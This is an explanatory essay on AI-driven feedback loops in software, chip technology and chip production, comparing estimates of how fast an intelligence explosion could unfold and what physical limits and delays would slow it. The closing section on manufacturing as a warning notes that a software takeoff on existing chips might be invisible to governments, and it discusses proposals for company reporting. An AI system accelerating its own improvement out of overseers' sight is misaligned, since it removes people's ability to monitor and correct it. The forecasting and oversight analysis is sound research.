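A feedback loop accelerates only if doubling the accumulated input more than doubles the output. In an example from Davidson and colleagues, 200 units of accumulated input yield 20 units of output, and a tenth of the output goes back in as new input, so input grows by 2 units, or 1%. When input reaches 400 units, output has to be 40 for input to keep growing by 1%. If output is 60 by then, input grows by 1.5% and the loop is speeding up, but if output is only 30, input grows by 0.75% and the loop is slowing down.

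World population met this condition for most of history. It took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million, but only 40 years to grow from 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people produced more food and more ideas, which supported still more people, until population stopped growing in line with the economy.

The condition for chips follows from the equation behind the returns to research:

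**growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ**

A is price-performance, E is research effort, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, and λ allows for duplicated work. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed budget. Doubling price-performance then doubles the number of AI researchers the budget can run, so E rises in proportion to A:

**growth rate of A = c · A^(λ − β)**

Here c is a constant. Growth speeds up if the returns to research, r = λ/β, are above 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 1, that is 63% as long if r = 3 and twice as long if r = 0.5.

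The estimate of 5.2 for chips is far above the threshold of 1, but it assumes that every research input grows, and AI mainly adds thinking. If thinking and experiments have equal weights, extra thinking alone initially has half the effect of growing both, so the returns start at 2.6. They then fall as thinking grows while the number of experiments stays fixed. With the elasticities of substitution used earlier, they reach 1 when thinking has grown about 4-fold (elasticity 0.5), 28-fold (0.7) or 300-fold (0.8). After that, the loop slows down unless chipmakers also run more experiments. AI companies could probably supply 28 times as much thinking quite quickly, so the acceleration might not last long.

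### Three loops

Chips are only one of the ways AI could improve AI. Davidson and colleagues describe three loops, according to what AI automates:

- **Software.** AI does the research and engineering of AI companies, improving training methods, data and the ways models use computing power.
- **Chip technology.** AI does the thinking behind chip research at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Each factory then produces better chips.
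- **Chip production.** AI and robots build and run the factories, and mine and transport the materials, so that the world makes more chips.

They measure progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it.

| Loop | Main delay in each cycle | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
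| Software | about 3 months, to train a new model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | many months, to bring new technology into fabs and make the chips | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years, to build fabs | 80% | 10⁵-fold |

The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest. Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software first and chip production last, because production needs capable robots. They add up the returns of all running loops, so software with returns of 0.7 and chip technology with returns of 0.6 would accelerate together, although neither would alone. They estimate a 75% chance of acceleration for software and chip technology combined, and a 90% chance for all three loops.

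Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so each factor of ten in the table equals about a year of recent progress. Davidson and colleagues sketch three ways a takeoff could go:

- In the gradual scenario, software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate progress. Robots and new factories eventually do so, starting from about the pace of 2020–2024.
- In the bumpy scenario, software improves about 1,000-fold in a rapid burst and then slows. Chips take over later, at first fairly slowly.
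- In the rapid scenario, software improves at least a million-fold within months. The resulting AI then shortens the delays in chipmaking, so the chip loops start fast.

The loops also differ in who would control them. A software takeoff would favour whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States. Progress that depended on chip technology would give some power to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Progress that depended on production would give China and the Gulf states a larger role.

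#### How much of this is data

The 50% figure for software has the most data behind it. Epoch AI estimated returns of 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for training image-recognition models and 3.5 for software that solves logic problems. After adjusting for smarter models and limited computing power, Davidson and Houlden estimated 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* That range extends well to both sides of 1, so 50% is a reasonable reading.

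Davidson and colleagues base their 65% for chip technology on measured returns of about 5, which they multiply by an assumed 60% share for thinking to get 3. They double that to 6 because better chips also allow companies to train smarter models, then lower it to about 4 because the easiest improvements will be gone. They reduce it again, by an unspecified amount, because current technology is approaching its limits.

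The conclusion is fairly robust to doubts about the first number. If production caused half of past progress, the same calculation starts from 2.6 and ends at about 2.1, still above 1. But without the doubling for smarter models it ends at 1.04, so the margin above 1 comes almost entirely from that adjustment, which is itself a rough estimate.

The 80% for chip production rests on the argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives returns of exactly 1, and that any improvement they make to robot technology raises returns above 1. Scarce materials would lower returns, though innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity. The argument assumes robots that can do all the work, which don't exist yet. All the percentages leave out regulation and other human decisions.

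#### How far away the limits are

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) explains the last column of the table. For software, it compares AI training with human learning. A person learns over a lifetime with about 10²⁴ operations, and Forethought expected GPT-6 to need about 10²⁹, or 10⁵ times as many. It adds another four to ten factors of ten because people spend little of their lives on focused study and evolution was a blind search. The 10¹² is the middle of the resulting range, 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

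The figure for chips has firmer physics behind it. Landauer's limit sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. If one 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits, a perfect chip could do 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. That is 3 million times the roughly 10¹³ that chips managed in early 2025, a gain that Forethought rounds down. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could go further. Nobody knows how to build a chip that comes close to the limit, and Epoch AI expects only about a 200-fold gain within the current paradigm. At the recent rate of improvement of 40% a year, chips would reach that gain in about 16 years.

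Energy limits chip production. Forethought estimated that AI chips used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity. It assumes that this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures, which together allow a 300,000-fold increase. AI's share was probably closer to 0.5% by the start of 2026, but this hardly matters because it reduces the room for growth by only a factor of two or three.

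These ceilings are of little use for predicting the first years of a takeoff. Even the nearest one, the 200-fold gain in current chips, allows seven or eight doublings, and each one takes chipmakers time.

### What delay does

Ord calls the time for one trip around a feedback loop its generation time. It ranges from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the software around itself, to months, for better training methods, to decades, for a successor to EUV lithography. The following table assumes that each trip doubles performance:

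| Time for one cycle | Cycles in three years | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months (chips) | 2 | 4-fold |
| 9 months (faster chips) | 4 | 16-fold |
| 3 months (software) | 12 | 4,096-fold |

The software row assumes a doubling every three-month cycle, which is probably too fast. A recent estimate is that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. If that continues, software will improve 256-fold in three years, still far more than chips could at either speed.

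Even 18 months is optimistic for a chip. In the design cycle worked out earlier, a chip took 39 months to go from the start of design to volume production, and would still take 15 months if AI made the design instant. Wafers and packages spend five to seven months in production, so nine months would leave only two to four for everything else. Annual releases don't shorten the loop, because Nvidia starts each project years before it ships. AI that runs on this year's chips can help with the later stages of projects already under way, but it can only influence the architecture of chips that arrive years later.

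New chips also have to supply a large share of total computing power before they make much difference. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, about half of the world's AI computing power comes from chips made in the past year. A new generation therefore needs about a year of production to match the combined computing power of all earlier chips.

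Ord proves that infinite growth in finite time, as in Solomonoff's example, requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough to fit infinitely many cycles into a finite period. If cycles have a minimum length, growth cannot become infinite in finite time, however much each cycle achieves. Suppose that in Solomonoff's example no doubling can take less than nine months. The doublings take 24, 12, 9, 9 and 9 months, and so on. After four years, speed has risen 8-fold instead of without limit, and from then on it grows about 2.5-fold a year. This is steady exponential growth, though much faster than the recent 49% a year in price-performance.

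Ord expects an intelligence explosion to unfold roughly in three stages, with growth speeding up as AI replaces human researchers, then settling at a high constant rate, and finally levelling off. Even with a fixed cycle time, growth could accelerate if each generation improved on the last by an ever larger factor, but there has been no sign of that in chips.

Davidson and colleagues reply that the delays themselves can shrink. They expect AI to first automate the parts with the shortest delays, such as designing chips that existing fabs can print, and the resulting progress to help shorten the rest. Improvements to EUV machines take longer because ASML has to build them and fabs have to install them. They think effective compute could, in principle, eventually double in about a day. As evidence that physical production can be very fast, they note that the number of fruit flies, and so of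 fruit fly brains, can double in days. But a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software, and the comparison doesn't show how soon fabs could speed up.

### A software takeoff that outruns the chips

If software progress accelerates strongly, the takeoff could be largely over before AI-designed chips arrive. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) leave hardware out of their main analysis because hardware depends on "years-long manufacturing and construction cycles", while AI companies can use better software almost at once. They add that AI-driven hardware improvements would make an intelligence explosion more likely.

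Existing chips could run a very large AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day and that a day of a researcher's work takes about 500,000. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than current models, that is enough for the work of 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. Anthropic reports that in August 2026 AI did 26% of the company's research and development largely on its own, with only broad human supervision, up from 1% in March.

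Chan and colleagues then calculate how quickly progress could speed up after full automation. Averaging estimates from three fields of AI research gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the last. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Over those 17 months, the computing power sold each year would grow about 3.7-fold if recent growth continued, but companies would have designed nearly all of those chips before the takeoff began.

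The calculation leaves out training time. By the third doubling, software quality would be doubling in 2.6 months, less than the three months or more that a large training run takes, and the ninth doubling would take about two weeks. Takeoff could still be fast, because a single training run can deliver more than one doubling and companies can improve a finished model without retraining it, but 17 months seems too short. The returns are also uncertain, since the ranges for two of the three fields include values below 1.

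The most serious objection is that software research needs computing power for experiments, not just researchers. If experiments have to grow as fast as the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone can't produce an intelligence explosion. Past estimates of the returns to software research may also be too high, because computing power grew quickly in the same years and some software gains only work at large scale. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and that AI might find better ways to make such predictions. They consider the evidence mixed. If the objection is right, software progress would depend on the supply of chips, and the chip loops would matter much sooner.

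### A slower takeoff in which chips set the pace

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, describes a rival camp, mostly economists, who doubt that software progress can accelerate by itself and expect chips and robots to drive a takeoff over 5 to 20 years. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* presents a model of the whole economy in which growth rises to between 2 and 20 times its historical average as AI automates more tasks over roughly a decade. According to 80,000 Hours, under the model's default assumptions world output doubles within five years and is 30 times as large after fifteen.

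Part of the loop in this scenario is financial, because more chips run more AI workers, who earn revenue that pays for more chips. 80,000 Hours argues that the evidence for this loop is stronger than for the software loop. The leading AI companies have increased their computing power 3–4-fold a year and their revenue 4–5-fold. Research has also produced much larger gains in chips than in software. 80,000 Hours calculates from Bloom and colleagues' data that doubling research effort raises chip performance 5.6-fold, or about 2.5 doublings. Davidson estimates five doublings from the same spending data but with a different measure of progress, so both estimates are well above one doubling.

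The main difficulty is that money turns into chips slowly. While memory or EUV machines are scarce, extra spending mostly raises prices. Each cycle of this loop includes building fabs, so growth may be slow for many years even if returns per cycle are high.

The best reply is that the feedback loops can work together. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research sectors that make one another more productive, while higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. Hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. Ord's proof is a reason to doubt that growth would become infinite, because models of this kind let improvements feed back without delay. But six years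 is long enough for four 18-month chip generations, so chips could contribute a good deal to a takeoff on that timescale.

### How the AI Futures model treats hardware

The AI Futures Project maintains the most detailed public model of takeoff. Its treatment of hardware shows how much chips matter at different speeds.

AI 2027's original takeoff model held computing power fixed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaces it with a model in which computing power grows along a path that the forecasters choose in advance. AI in this model can speed up software research but not chip research or production. With the median settings, improvements in AI's research judgement alone are not enough to make progress accelerate. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the last, and doublings speed up in only 38% of the simulations. In many runs the takeoff therefore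 depends on growth in computing power, which the model may underestimate.

The forecasters correct for this by hand. With Eli Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within one year of an AI that can do all of a company's coding, and a 43% chance that it arrives within three. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60%, and attributes much of the three-year increase to the automation of hardware research, chip production and the wider economy. The one-year increase is smaller, as one would expect given the delays in chipmaking.

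The forecasters' *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added the time needed to train new models, which made takeoffs somewhat slower. The update still leaves out AI-driven hardware progress. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, writes that including it would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". Halstead therefore caps each simulated takeoff at two, five or ten years, or sets no cap, with equal probability.

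Tom Davidson's earlier Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published, did include the automation of hardware research. Its successors study software in more detail but mostly treat chips more simply:

| Model | Computing power | Can AI speed up chip progress? |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | grows | yes |
| GATE | grows with investment | yes |
| AI 2027 takeoff model | fixed | no |
| AI Futures model | grows along a chosen path | no, but forecasters adjust the results |
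| Chan and colleagues' calculation | left out | no |

The simplification matters little in a forecast of a one-year takeoff. In a forecast of a three-to-ten-year takeoff, it leaves out what could be the main source of acceleration, and the only correction for that omission is a forecaster's guess.

### Manufacturing as a brake and a warning

A third view is that factories will slow a takeoff enough for people to see it coming. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists hardware and the pace of experiments among the limits that could prevent a runaway feedback loop. The chip production loop also needs robots, which have to be built in factories. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates possible production rates from factory construction times and the supply of components, since robots can't be copied like software, however high the demand.

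Building more chipmaking capacity is slow and hard to hide. A company that wanted ten times as many chips would need new fabs and EUV machines, and governments would see the construction sites and machine orders years before the chips existed.

But this warning covers only the feedback loops that need factories. A software takeoff would run on chips that companies already own, and outsiders might see nothing until a much more capable model appeared. The need for more chips would still slow the takeoff if software research needed far more computing power for experiments. Otherwise, governments would need information from inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues propose that companies report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms improve, and Ord suggests that they also report their generation times.

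Physical work might also speed up before capable robots exist. *The Industrial Explosion* argues that AI could direct human workers so well that they would nearly match or exceed the productivity of today's best workers. 80,000 Hours points out that American car factories switched to building military aircraft in the Second World War, and thinks that today's car factories could produce 100 million to a billion robots a year. Both changes would help most with construction and ordinary parts. A car factory can't make the mirrors for an EUV machine, and better instructions don't shorten the months a wafer spends in a fab.

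A fast software takeoff could also weaken the warning from fab construction, because the resulting AI might find quicker ways to build fabs, making estimates based on today's construction times too long. Chip design would give less warning than construction, since existing fabs can make better designs, but the time from the start of a project to its first deployment is often public. For Jalapeño it will be about 29 months, counting from the first hiring. If several companies got new architectures into data centres in about a year, the chip technology loop would have become much faster, even without any new fabs.
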